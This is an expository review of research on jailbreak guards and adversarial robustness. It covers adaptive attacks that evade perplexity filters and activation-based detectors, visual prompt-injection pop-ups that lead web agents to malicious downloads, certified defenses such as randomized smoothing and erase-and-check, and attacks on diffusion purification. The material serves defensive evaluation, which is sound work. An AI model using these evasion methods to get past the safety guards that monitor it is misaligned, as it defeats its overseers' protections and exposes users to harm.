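An attacker needs one prompt that gets past both the generator and the guard. An attack on the whole system searches for such a prompt from the start, whereas a prompt designed against the generator alone gets past the guard only by chance.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B behind a perplexity filter, a simple guard that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter should catch attack strings found by numerical search, because they usually look like gibberish. With 100 search steps, attacks designed against the generator alone succeeded on the guarded system 8% of the time, while attacks designed against the whole system succeeded 88% of the time, and 99.3% with up to 500 steps.

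The filter was therefore effective only against attackers who did not account for it. It blocked most of the attack strings that work on the generator, but a search could still find one that passed. A guard that detects harmful meaning may leave fewer such strings, since a prompt changed enough to look harmless may no longer contain a harmful request.

Mistakes in an attack can also make a defense look strong. When the search and the final test split the text into tokens differently, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to 9.3%, almost as much as when the attacker ignored the guard. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defense works until the testers have checked their attack for such mistakes.

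Chen and colleagues used the full method to attack seven defenses on three models. The four deterministic defenses, which always treat the same input the same way, refused between 0% and 2% of the forbidden requests. The three randomized defenses, which delete or replace random words or characters, still refused 62% to 88%.

Chen and colleagues call the second range a loose bound because the true figures may be far lower. The attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to turn a harmful request into one that a safety detector should consider harmless, so real robustness should have been low. Randomness makes the search unreliable, since an attack string may score well on one run by chance and fail on the next. A failed search does not prove that no attack exists, so Chen and colleagues also computed certificates, which are proven lower bounds on robustness.

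Guards that read a generator's activations have the same weakness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested one called HiddenDetect, which compares the activations with a pattern typical of refusals. They added a term to the attack's objective that pushed the activations away from this pattern. On Llama 2, 81% of the attacks jailbroke the model and 78% did so undetected, so the guard caught almost none of the successful attacks. The team's own detector, which follows the activations through all the layers, still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on another model. However, the team also designed the attack on its own detector, and some of the defenses that failed in 2018 had also withstood their designers' attacks.

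### Web agents under adaptive visual attack

A web agent may work from screenshots of pages, and an attacker can put misleading content in them. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages that imitate ten real websites. Each page shows an ordinary-looking pop-up whose button leads to a malicious download, a fake login page or a request for permissions. The destination appears only in the page's code, so the screenshot doesn't show it.

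The adaptive attacker knew how each defense worked but could not read its weights. It had at most ten attempts per page and used a small open model with 8 billion parameters to redesign the pop-ups. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful action. Computer-use agents work from screenshots alone, while browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields.

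| Defense | Computer-use: fixed | Adaptive | Browser-use: fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (checks the screenshot) | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Examples of safe behavior in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| WARD-2B (classifies the page) | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |

Without any defense, the fixed pages succeeded in 92.0% of computer-use runs and 89.3% of browser-use runs. The adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent, averaged over all the defenses. Several of these defenses had stopped nearly all attacks from an older benchmark whose pop-ups stated the malicious request openly.

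SnapGuard did well on the fixed pages largely by accident. Nearly all of its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and the plain borders of many test pages triggered this check. The adaptive attacker could change the background.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on the attack pages. None of the fixed attacks succeeded against the retrained guard, but it flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups on computer-use agents and 76.7% on browser-use agents, up from 1.1% on both. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. This test also does not show how the retrained guard would perform against a new adaptive attack.

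Taking a screenshot transforms a web page and removes the pop-up's destination, the only fact that separates these harmful pop-ups from harmless ones. A guard that reads only the screenshot has to guess from the pop-up's appearance, which the attacker controls. The agent's click still leads to the hidden destination, so limiting the guard to the screenshot does not weaken the attack.

### The complexity of attack and defense

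Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, offer a mathematical explanation for why so many defenses fail. They study classifiers f built from ReLU units, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. To attack an input x, someone has to solve

∃ x′ within ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

To make the classifier robust on x, its developer has to find parameters θ that solve

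∃ θ such that, ∀ x′ within ε of x, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x).

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The attacker can check a candidate x′ by running the classifier, but the developer can check a candidate θ only by proving that no x′ solves the attacker's problem.

Marro and Lombardi prove that the attacker's problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The developer's problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that would be in NP if any NP question could be answered in a single step. If Σ₂ᵖ is strictly harder than NP, as complexity theorists widely conjecture, then robust training is harder than attacking, even for a single input.

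The proof constructs networks that compute logical formulas, so it concerns the worst case. Networks that developers train may be easier to defend or easier to attack.

The result covers robustness fixed during training, and Marro and Lombardi show that checking each input as it arrives can reverse the result. Their method, Counter-Attack, attacks its own classifier on every input and flags the input if it finds a differently labeled one within ε. If an attacker changes the label by moving x to x′, at most ε away, the check flags x′ because x is within ε of it and has a different label. To succeed with a larger change, the attacker needs an x′ that shares its wrong label with every input within ε. Finding such an x′ is a problem of the ∃∀ form and is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running the check is only NP-hard.

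The check is closely related to the detector in Tramèr's reduction, which also rejects inputs that lie near a differently labeled one. Both require an exact search that is too slow for large models. Even on networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, the experiments took roughly 45,000 processor-core hours. Faster approximate attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labeled input by only 2% to 5% on average, so they could replace the exact search, but without the full guarantee. The check will also flag almost every input if the underlying classifier is fragile.

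The exception does not automatically cover a guard that masks or blurs each input as it arrives. The proof depends on searching for nearby inputs with a different label, which such a guard does not do.

### How the costs grow

Complexity classes give little indication of how much computing power attack and defense require on real models. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly on classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. The defender used adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the model and trains it on the results, and the attacker ran a longer search. On the spam task, when the defender doubled the computing power used for training, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep succeeding 2% of the time. This was true for every model size studied, so the attacker gained if both sides doubled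 their computing power.

Larger models shifted the balance toward the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could require less compute than attack if the trend continues. The same trend puts small guards at a disadvantage. Without adversarial training, size did not reliably help, and a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Adversarial training against attack strings at the end of a text did not reliably protect models when the string came at the beginning.

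The computation an attack needs also depends on the method. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the arithmetic operations needed to jailbreak unguarded generators on half of a set of forbidden requests. With the GCG search, a model with 7 billion parameters took twenty times as many operations as one with 0.5 billion, but with ready-made jailbreak templates it took only 2.8 times as many. An attacker can choose the templates, and even the GCG runs took only about one to three minutes per request on a single graphics processor.

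A defender can also spend more computing power on each input by letting a model reason longer before it answers. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning makes a model more robust when the reasoning is hidden from attackers and less robust when they can read it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the extra computation helps more if the developer has already made the model robust.

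### Are such attackers realistic?

Few real attackers have the access that white-box tests assume. Ordinary users cannot read a commercial guard's weights or confidence scores, and a provider may suspend an account that sets off the guard too often. Chen and colleagues accept that a defense with almost no robustness in their tests may still be useful against attackers who know less.

Ehghaghi and colleagues object that success rates don't measure how much effort an attack takes. In a test that allows ten attempts, a model that complies on the first and a model that complies only on the tenth both have a 100% attack success rate, though the second takes ten times as much work to break. They argue that developers should aim to make attacks take more effort than they are worth, and that tests should report that effort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports it in dollars, estimating the price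 of a reusable jailbreak from the cost of each test query and from how common and varied the working jailbreaks are.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to learn whether a defense works, and that security engineers normally assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power. A defense may legitimately rely on the attacker's limited computing power if breaking the defense would take more computation than any existing technology can supply, as with encryption. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day does not offer that kind of security.

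The evidence on the guards tested here favors the reply, because attackers with modest means also succeeded. The web-agent attacker had ten attempts and no access to weights. In Nasr and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the four guards raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to between 21 and 46. The automated search received the guards' confidence scores, which many real systems hide, but the human participants succeeded in every scenario with only limited feedback.

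The objection is stronger for specialized guards around the newest models, where finding a jailbreak may take a skilled team hours or longer. For these guards, it is more useful for a developer to know how much effort an attack takes than whether one exists. But that measure has to account for reuse, because an attacker who spends a week finding a universal jailbreak can use it to get many forbidden answers until the developer blocks it.

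## Randomized smoothing of guards and of generators

A certificate, unlike a failed attack, proves that no alteration of the input up to a given size, called the certified radius, can change a guard's verdict. Randomized smoothing is one of the few ways to get certificates for large models. It runs a classifier on many randomly modified copies of an input and takes a vote over the results. The modifications remove information from each copy, so the certified radius depends on how well the classifier works without that information.

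### The guarantee for noisy images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, study a classifier that works as follows:

1. Add random noise to every color value of the picture, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on the noisy copy and record its label.
3. Repeat this many times and output the most common label.

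Suppose a guard labels a share p of the noisy copies of a picture "harmful", and an attacker then changes the picture by a distance d. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the color values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof gives the lowest share of "harmful" labels that could remain after the change.

The attacker's move shifts the cloud of noisy copies by d. The proof uses only the guard's p, so it must hold for the worst guard with that p. Such a guard misclassifies the pictures that the shift makes more common, which lie furthest in the direction of the move. Its boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to the move, and it labels only the pictures on the near side "harmful".

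Now only the position along the direction of the move matters. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse function. Before the attack, a share p of the copies lies on the near side, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original picture. After the attack, it is σΦ⁻¹(p) − d away from the new one. The share of copies that the worst guard still labels "harmful" is

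Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

The guard keeps its verdict if this share is above one half, which is true whenever d is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 if the guard flags 99% of the copies and 0.42 if it flags 80%. The formula applies to any classifier, and Cohen and colleagues prove that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labeled 67% of the pictures correctly and had a certificate of at least 0.5 for 49%. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of the pictures had a certificate of at least 3.

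These radii are small compared with the noise, which has a length of about 194 for σ = 0.5 on a picture with 150,528 color values. They are also small compared with common attacks. Changing every color value by 8 steps out of 255 moves the picture by about 12, four times the largest radius that Cohen and colleagues list.

### Masking words

A defender can smooth text by masking some of its tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads), since text has no color values to blur. Chen and colleagues, whose attacks broke four deterministic defenses for language models, also derive a guarantee for the case where smoothing masks each token with probability β and the attacker replaces d tokens.

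With probability β^d, the masks cover all d replaced tokens. The copy then looks exactly as it would have without the attack, and so does the guard's verdict. In the other copies, a share of 1 − β^d, at least one replaced token is visible. In the worst case, the guard would have flagged every one of these copies before the attack and flags none of them afterwards. If the guard flagged a share p of the copies before the attack, its score afterwards is therefore at least

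p − (1 − β^d).

The table gives the radius for a guard that blocks when it flags at least half of the copies.

| Tokens masked (β) | Copies flagged before the attack (p) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 0 tokens |
| 90% | 98% | 6 tokens |
| 90% | 80% | 3 tokens |
| 95% | 98% | 12 tokens |

The guarantee covers more replaced tokens if the guard stays accurate with more of the text masked. With half of the tokens masked, a single replaced token is visible in half of the copies, which is enough to overturn the vote. With 90% masked, six replaced tokens are all hidden in 53% of the copies, so the score is at least 0.98 − (1 − 0.53) = 0.51. A seventh lowers the bound to 0.46, which no longer guarantees a majority. If the heavier masking also hides evidence of harm, so that p falls from 98% to 80%, the radius drops from six tokens to three.

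The invented ransomware request from earlier shows how demanding this is. Twelve of its words pointed to its purpose, and the guard needed at least four of them unmasked to flag it. With half of the words masked, that guard flags 93% of the copies and gets no certificate. With 90% masked, it flags fewer than 3%. A guard that blocks on one such word would flag 72% of these copies and get a radius of two, but it would also block many harmless requests. For that guard to flag 98% of the copies, the request would need 38 such words.

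### Classifying from 2% of the pixels

Image classifiers can do without a surprising amount. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, kept a few randomly chosen pixels of each picture, blanked out the rest and let a classifier vote on 10,000 such copies. The attacker may change ρ pixels in any way. If a picture has n pixels and each copy keeps k of them, the share of votes for any class can change by at most

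1 − C(n − ρ, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of n. This is the probability that a copy shows at least one changed pixel, so the reasoning is the same as for masked words.

| Pictures | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary classifier | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 45 of 784 (5.7%) | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
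| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 75 of 1,024 (7.3%) | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 of 50,176 (2.0%) | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

For the digits, eight changed pixels can affect at most 38% of the copies, so the certificate holds whenever the correct digit gets at least 88% of the votes. Keeping 100 pixels instead of 45 raised accuracy to 98.8% but halved the median certified radius to four pixels. Keeping only five lowered accuracy to 32% and left most pictures without a certificate.

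Removing 98% of the pixels lowered the ImageNet classifier's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. An image editor given only the remaining 2% would have to generate the rest. This is good evidence that a classifier can still predict the right label after a loss that would ruin a detailed output.

But the objects in these photographs usually cover many pixels. In the pictures of everyday dangers discussed earlier, the dangerous region covered a median of only 2.65% of the image. At ImageNet's size, a copy with 1,000 pixels would show about 27 pixels of a region that size, perhaps too few to recognize a missing railing.

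Certificates are also larger when the classifier can distinguish missing pixels from original ones. A rival method that replaced the removed pixels with random colors had a median certificate on ImageNet of one pixel instead of 16. Levine and Feizi calculate that a copy with blanks carries more than twice as much information about the picture as a copy with random colors when both keep about the same number of original pixels.

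Certificates can be very conservative because they must hold for the worst possible classifier with a given vote. On the digits, an actual attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the smoothed classifier, compared with 9 for an ordinary one. Using more knowledge of the data can improve certificates. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) reports a method with better certificates than randomized ablation at most radii, on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images.

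### Certificates for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues applied smoothing to guards that were language models instructed to label requests as safe or unsafe. They used 50 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Smoothing either masked 10% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, and another model repaired the text before the guard read it. The guard built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens with random replacement and 2.00 with masking.

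These radii depend on a very low threshold. The guard blocks a request if it flags more than 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000. At a threshold of 10% or 50%, the average radius was zero in every configuration the researchers checked. This is because, with β = 0.1, the masks cover a given token in only 10% of the copies, so by the formula the guaranteed score cannot exceed 0.1 after a single replacement.

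Even with the low threshold, a radius of two requires the guard to miss fewer than β² = 1% of the copies before the attack, and a radius of three requires fewer than 0.1%.

Heavier masking did not help with these short requests. For a guard built on Llama 3 8B, raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the average radius from 1.82 tokens to 0.12, because the masks often hid the few words that revealed the harm. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens someone would have to remove before each request lost its harmful meaning. By their estimate, a guard that always judged the meaning correctly could have an average radius of at most 2.12. The certificates for GPT-4o are already close to this limit, so a better proof could improve them only slightly on such requests.

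Repeating a request gives the guard more chances to detect the harm. With 25% of the tokens replaced at random, the Llama guard's average radius rose from 1.06 to 6.62 when the researchers wrote each request five times in a row. Smoothing works best when the evidence of harm is repeated like this, but an attacker has no reason to repeat it.

The average radius was also larger, at 6.41 tokens, in a setting designed for attack strings at the end of a prompt. In this setting, smoothing left the first ten tokens of the request unchanged and randomly replaced 25% of the tokens in the rest of the request and in padding added after it. The radius covers only replacements after the first ten tokens.

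In this setting, stronger smoothing did increase the radius. With masking, the radius grew from 6.57 tokens at β = 0.25 to 12.35 at β = 0.5. At β = 1 it was infinite because the guard read only the first ten tokens. Ten tokens are apparently enough to recognize the harm in most of these requests, but the guard would miss a request that becomes harmful only after the tenth.

### Why a generator's output is harder to certify

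The bound also applies to generators. A developer could let the generator answer every masked copy, have a judge mark each answer as safe or unsafe, and calculate a lower bound on the share of safe answers after an attack. Chen and colleagues describe this approach but certify only the guards, because the bound is too weak to be useful for outputs.

Guards and generators need different thresholds. A guard can block a request when it flags one copy in 22,000, provided that it almost never flags a copy of a harmless request. For a generator, a guarantee that one answer in 22,000 will be safe is worthless. If the developer wants at least 90% of the answers to be safe after a single replaced token, the formula requires β to be at least 0.9. The generator would then have to answer prompts that are missing nine tenths of their words.

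Many attack strings work by making the generator start its reply with the word "sure". A developer could try to certify only that the generator does not do this, but this narrower guarantee would give no protection against attacks that aim for a different opening.

Certifying what an answer contains is harder still, because two long answers to the same question are rarely identical. After 1,000 noisy copies of the input, every answer may have one vote. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the most common output with the most central one. The method needs a measure of distance between outputs. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, and returns the ball's center.

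Call the result c for the original input and c′ for the attacked one. The smoothing formula for noisy images gives a radius R such that, for every small enough attack, more than half of the outputs lie within R of c. The smallest ball around c′ contains at least half of the same outputs, and its radius is at most R. Together the two balls hold more than 100% of the outputs, so they must share at least one. Going from c to c′ through that shared output gives

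distance(c, c′) ≤ 2R.

Finding the exact center is often too slow, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the bound to 3R. The bound weakens to 10R for a measure of how similar two pictures look. They typically used 10,000 noisy copies to compute an output and a million to certify it.

The result is useful when a small error in the output does little harm. For a face detector, the method guaranteed that the box drawn around a face would overlap by at least 80% with the box for the original picture. But a written answer can become harmful through a change that is small by most measures of distance between texts, such as removing "not" from a medical instruction or changing one character in a program. A bound on how much an answer can change also does not establish that the answer is safe.

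### Turning answers into votes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) smooths a generator by taking a majority vote over judgments of its answers. The defense makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a few percent of the characters in each. The generator answers every copy, and a judge classifies each answer as a successful jailbreak or not. The user receives one of the answers whose classification matches the majority.

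The defense worked well against attack strings found by numerical search, such as those from GCG. Without it, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Using more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replacing characters in each brought both rates below 1%. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, reduced the rate on Vicuna to 13.9%. On Vicuna and GPT-4, the defense only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a language model writes readable prompts.

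The user receives an answer to an altered prompt, which lowers the answer's quality. With 5% of the characters altered in each of 20 copies of each prompt, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%.

Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the altered copies only to decide whether to answer the original prompt. It answers unless every copy leads to a jailbreak. They report similar robustness, and the variant performed as well as the undefended generator on a test of following instructions.

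In this variant, one model votes on degraded copies of the prompt, while the user gets an answer to the original. Its robustness is hard to explain from the rule as described. If altering the characters breaks an attack string, the model refuses the copies, the vote is "safe", and the generator answers the original prompt with the attack string intact. A guard should instead treat refusals on the altered copies as a reason to block.

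SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack is fragile. It applies to an attack string that stops working once at least k of its characters change. Let α be the probability that an altered copy changes enough of them. With N copies, the probability that the defense returns a safe answer is

Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

For ten copies and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. If the attacker finds a string that survives alteration more often and α falls to 0.3, it is 15%, and voting does worse than a single altered copy would.

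The proof doesn't rule out sturdier strings. Robey and colleagues searched for them by attacking an approximation of their defense and found none that did better than ordinary GCG strings. But the earlier tests of randomized defenses showed that such a search can fail simply because randomness disrupts it.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random character changes with rewordings that keep the meaning. It reports that this method balances robustness and answer quality better than the other defenses it compares.

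### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, a guard that doesn't rely on a majority vote. It blocks a prompt if a safety classifier flags the full prompt or any version of it with some tokens erased. To defend against attack strings at the end of a prompt, it erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20.

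If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened prompts that erase-and-check tests is the original request. If the classifier flags that request, erase-and-check blocks the attacked prompt, whatever the attacker added. The certified detection rate is therefore the share of harmful requests without added tokens that the classifier flags.

With Llama 2 as the classifier, this rate was 92%, and the method passed 97% of harmless prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, the method detected all 120 harmful test prompts and passed 98% of the harmless ones. Without erasing, attack strings of 20 tokens made DistilBERT label every harmful prompt as safe.

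Attackers mostly want to make harmful requests look harmless, and seldom the reverse. Erase-and-check exploits this asymmetry, which randomized smoothing ignores. Kumar and colleagues report that erase-and-check gives much better certificates than smoothing. Its guarantee does not cover attacks that make a harmless input look harmful. Such attacks could matter when a guard also reads web pages or emails written by outsiders, who might want to block a user's request.

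A generator has no equivalent method. It could answer every erased version, but it would not know which answer the user wanted.

The number of versions grows quickly when the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. For an attacked prompt of 50 tokens, the guard has to check:

- 21 versions if the attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end;
- 811 versions if the attacker inserts one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere;
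- more than 18 million versions if the attacker scatters up to six tokens through the text.

In the tests with scattered tokens, DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt to allow for six of them, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single check. Checking more versions of a prompt also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, it would block 2% of harmless prompts with 21 versions and 56% with 811. Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts did fall faster when the method erased blocks from the middle. DistilBERT avoided most of this problem because its training data included fragments of harmless prompts.

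Checking only some of the versions saves time but gives up the guarantee. When the guard checked a random 30% of the versions used to detect attack strings at the end of a prompt, it still caught more than 90% of the GCG attacks.

### Rewording, overblocking and cost

Certificates for text cover a limited number of edited tokens, but attackers can reword a whole request. "Write a program that encrypts a company's files and demands payment" and "I need a tool that locks up a firm's documents until it pays" share almost no words in the same positions. A radius of two or even six tokens around the first sentence does not cover the second. Chen and colleagues' certificates do not cover insertions or deletions either. Adding one word at the start of a request shifts all the others, so it can count as replacing nearly every token. Erase-and-check handles added words but not rewording, because it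 relies on finding the original request intact inside the attacked prompt.

Some small edits to a request should change the guard's verdict. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by "Do not answer this", which a reader may reasonably consider harmless. A guard with a certified radius large enough to cover the added words would have to keep flagging the request.

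Their own tests may include such a case. When GPT-4o repaired the masked text before the guard built on Llama 3 8B judged it, the average radius was 2.76 tokens, above the estimated limit of 2.12 for a guard that follows the meaning. GPT-4o could apparently rebuild a harmful-looking request from the context after an edit had removed the harmful words.

A guard that labels everything "harmful" has a perfect certificate. It scores 100% with erase-and-check, and its certified radius is infinite with random token replacement. A certificate is therefore meaningful only together with the guard's false positive rate. Chen and colleagues based their low threshold on a test in which the guard flagged none of 100,000 altered copies of each prompt in a harmless set. They did not measure false positives on a separate set, so they have no independent estimate of how many harmless requests the guard would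 block.

The number of copies determines how much computation the guard needs. The guard classifies only a sample of all possible copies, so it has to use a cautious estimate of p. If it flags all N copies in the sample, the lower bound on p at 99% confidence is 0.01^(1/N). At β = 0.9 and a threshold of one half, ten flagged copies certify one token, 100 certify five, and 1,000 certify six.

Very low thresholds need far more copies of each request than higher ones do. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request, and computing all their certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. With 10,000 copies, the average radius for masking would have been 1.39 tokens instead of 1.64. A provider could perhaps run a small guard on 100 copies of each prompt, with a one-word verdict for each copy, but smoothing the generator would mean generating 100 full answers.

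## Cleaning images before a model sees them

Randomized smoothing requires a classifier to label noisy images, which most classifiers do badly. In purification, another model removes the noise first, so the method works with an existing classifier without retraining it.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, describe the best-known purifier, DiffPure. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. DiffPure works as follows:

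1. Choose a noise level t between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost nothing but noise).
2. Fade the picture x slightly and add random noise ε to every color value: x_t = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε. The number α(t) falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t rises.
3. Run the diffusion model from level t back to 0. At each step it estimates the noise and removes a little of it.
4. Give the result to the classifier.

To create a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and generates all the content. In purification, it starts from a noisy picture that is still recognizable, so it keeps the main shapes and fills in only the detail that the noise has covered.

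With a common setting, α(0.1) is about 0.9. Relative to the picture, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 steps out of 255, compared with the attacker's usual limit of 8. At t = 0.2, the standard deviation is about 92 steps.

More noise hides more of the attack because it makes attacked and clean pictures harder to tell apart. Nie and colleagues prove that the statistical difference between the two sets of pictures never grows as t rises. But the same reasoning applies to any two sets of pictures, including photographs of cats and photographs of dogs. They also prove that, with high probability,

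‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ √(e^(2γ(t)) − 1) + C₂ γ(t).

Here x is the clean picture, x̂ the purified one, δ the attacker's change, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The last two terms limit how much damage the cleaning itself can do, and this limit rises with the noise because γ(t) grows with t. The damage was considerable in tests by Liu and Wei, where purification raised the average distance from the clean original from 1.08 to 3.64.

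### The best noise level for a classifier

The best noise level hides the attack while leaving the label readable, so it depends on the size of the attacker's changes and on how much detail the label requires. Nie and colleagues used t = 0.1 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet. For a classifier that detects eyeglasses in large portraits, they doubled the attacker's limit to 16 steps and got the best result at t = 0.5. Eyeglasses probably remain visible under heavy noise because they cover many pixels in a large portrait.

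In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) varied the noise level on CIFAR-10 from t = 0.03 to t = 0.3. Accuracy on ordinary images fell as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack rose until about t = 0.2 and then fell.

They also tested GDMP, a related purifier that can steer the diffusion model toward pictures that resemble the input. The steering that worked best on ordinary pictures raised accuracy on them from 87.7% to 93.8%, but it lowered accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 6.9% because it preserved the attack along with the content.

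### Stronger tests of DiffPure

Nie and colleagues reported that a classifier given images cleaned by DiffPure correctly labeled 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 65.24% for the best classifier trained on adversarial examples without extra data. Computing an attack's gradients through a long denoising process takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory by solving a second equation for the gradient, but numerical errors can make that gradient inexact.

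Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) obtained exact gradients in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their attack saves the picture after each denoising step, then works backward, recalculating one step at a time. This takes about twice as long, but a longer process needs no more memory. The table shows how often the classifier was still right when given purified images.

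| Test of DiffPure | Gradients | CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | ImageNet, changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | From a second equation | 70.64% | 40.93% |
| Lee and Kim | From a shortened process | 46.84% | 38.71% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 41.76% | 22% |

The ImageNet figure of 22% comes from only 100 images, so it is less certain than the others. For CIFAR-10, *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar estimate of 45.83% using a different attack.

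The shortcut that broke the rounding defenses, which treats the cleaning step as if it changed nothing, works poorly against DiffPure. Du and colleagues measured 86% accuracy when they used it, so a tester who tried nothing else would have thought DiffPure very robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the shortcut is accurate for JPEG compression and simple blurring because they leave a clean picture nearly unchanged, whereas a diffusion purifier substantially alters even clean pictures.

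Testers can also make a defense look weaker than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported that DiffPure's accuracy under its attack was 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and judged each attacked picture by 50 purified copies instead of one, accuracy was 61.57%. Some of the attack's original successes had apparently depended on random noise that happened to favor it.

Purification now looks worse than training the classifier on attacks, at least on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim measured 66% accuracy for one classifier trained that way, under the same kind of attack that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 47%. Combining the two methods lowered accuracy. A larger classifier trained on attacks scored 69% by itself, 58% with a purifier at t = 0.1, and 53% with one at t = 0.2. The purifier evidently removed information that this classifier could have used.

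### What randomness contributes

DiffPure draws new noise each time, so an attacked picture may fool the classifier on one attempt and fail on the next. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out that an attacker can often resubmit the same picture. When they counted a picture as broken if any of several purified copies fooled the classifier, accuracy fell below 17.19%. A majority vote over many purified copies restored part of the robustness, but it requires running the purifier many times.

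Kassis and colleagues also explain why even a good image generator is vulnerable to attack. The diffusion model is a neural network with errors of its own, and an attacker with accurate gradients can exploit them to make the purifier produce a misleading picture.

They then designed an attack that changes broad areas of the picture smoothly, with neighboring pixels shifting together. Random noise hides such patterns less well than it hides separate changes to single pixels. The attack limits how different the picture looks, without the usual cap on each color value, and it brought accuracy close to 0% even with majority voting. *TARO* (2026) confirms this for two standard purifiers, which both scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10, but reports that its own newer purifier holds up much better.

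When Liu and Wei fixed the purifier's random choices and revealed them to the attacker, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. The table shows how the CIFAR-10 result depends on the noise level. A smaller remaining size means the purifier shrinks small changes to the input more.

| Noise level t | Remaining size of a small change | Accuracy under attack |
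|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 0.10 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 35.3% |

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also attributes most of the protection to randomness. In its test where the attacker knew the random choices, accuracy was 16.8%.

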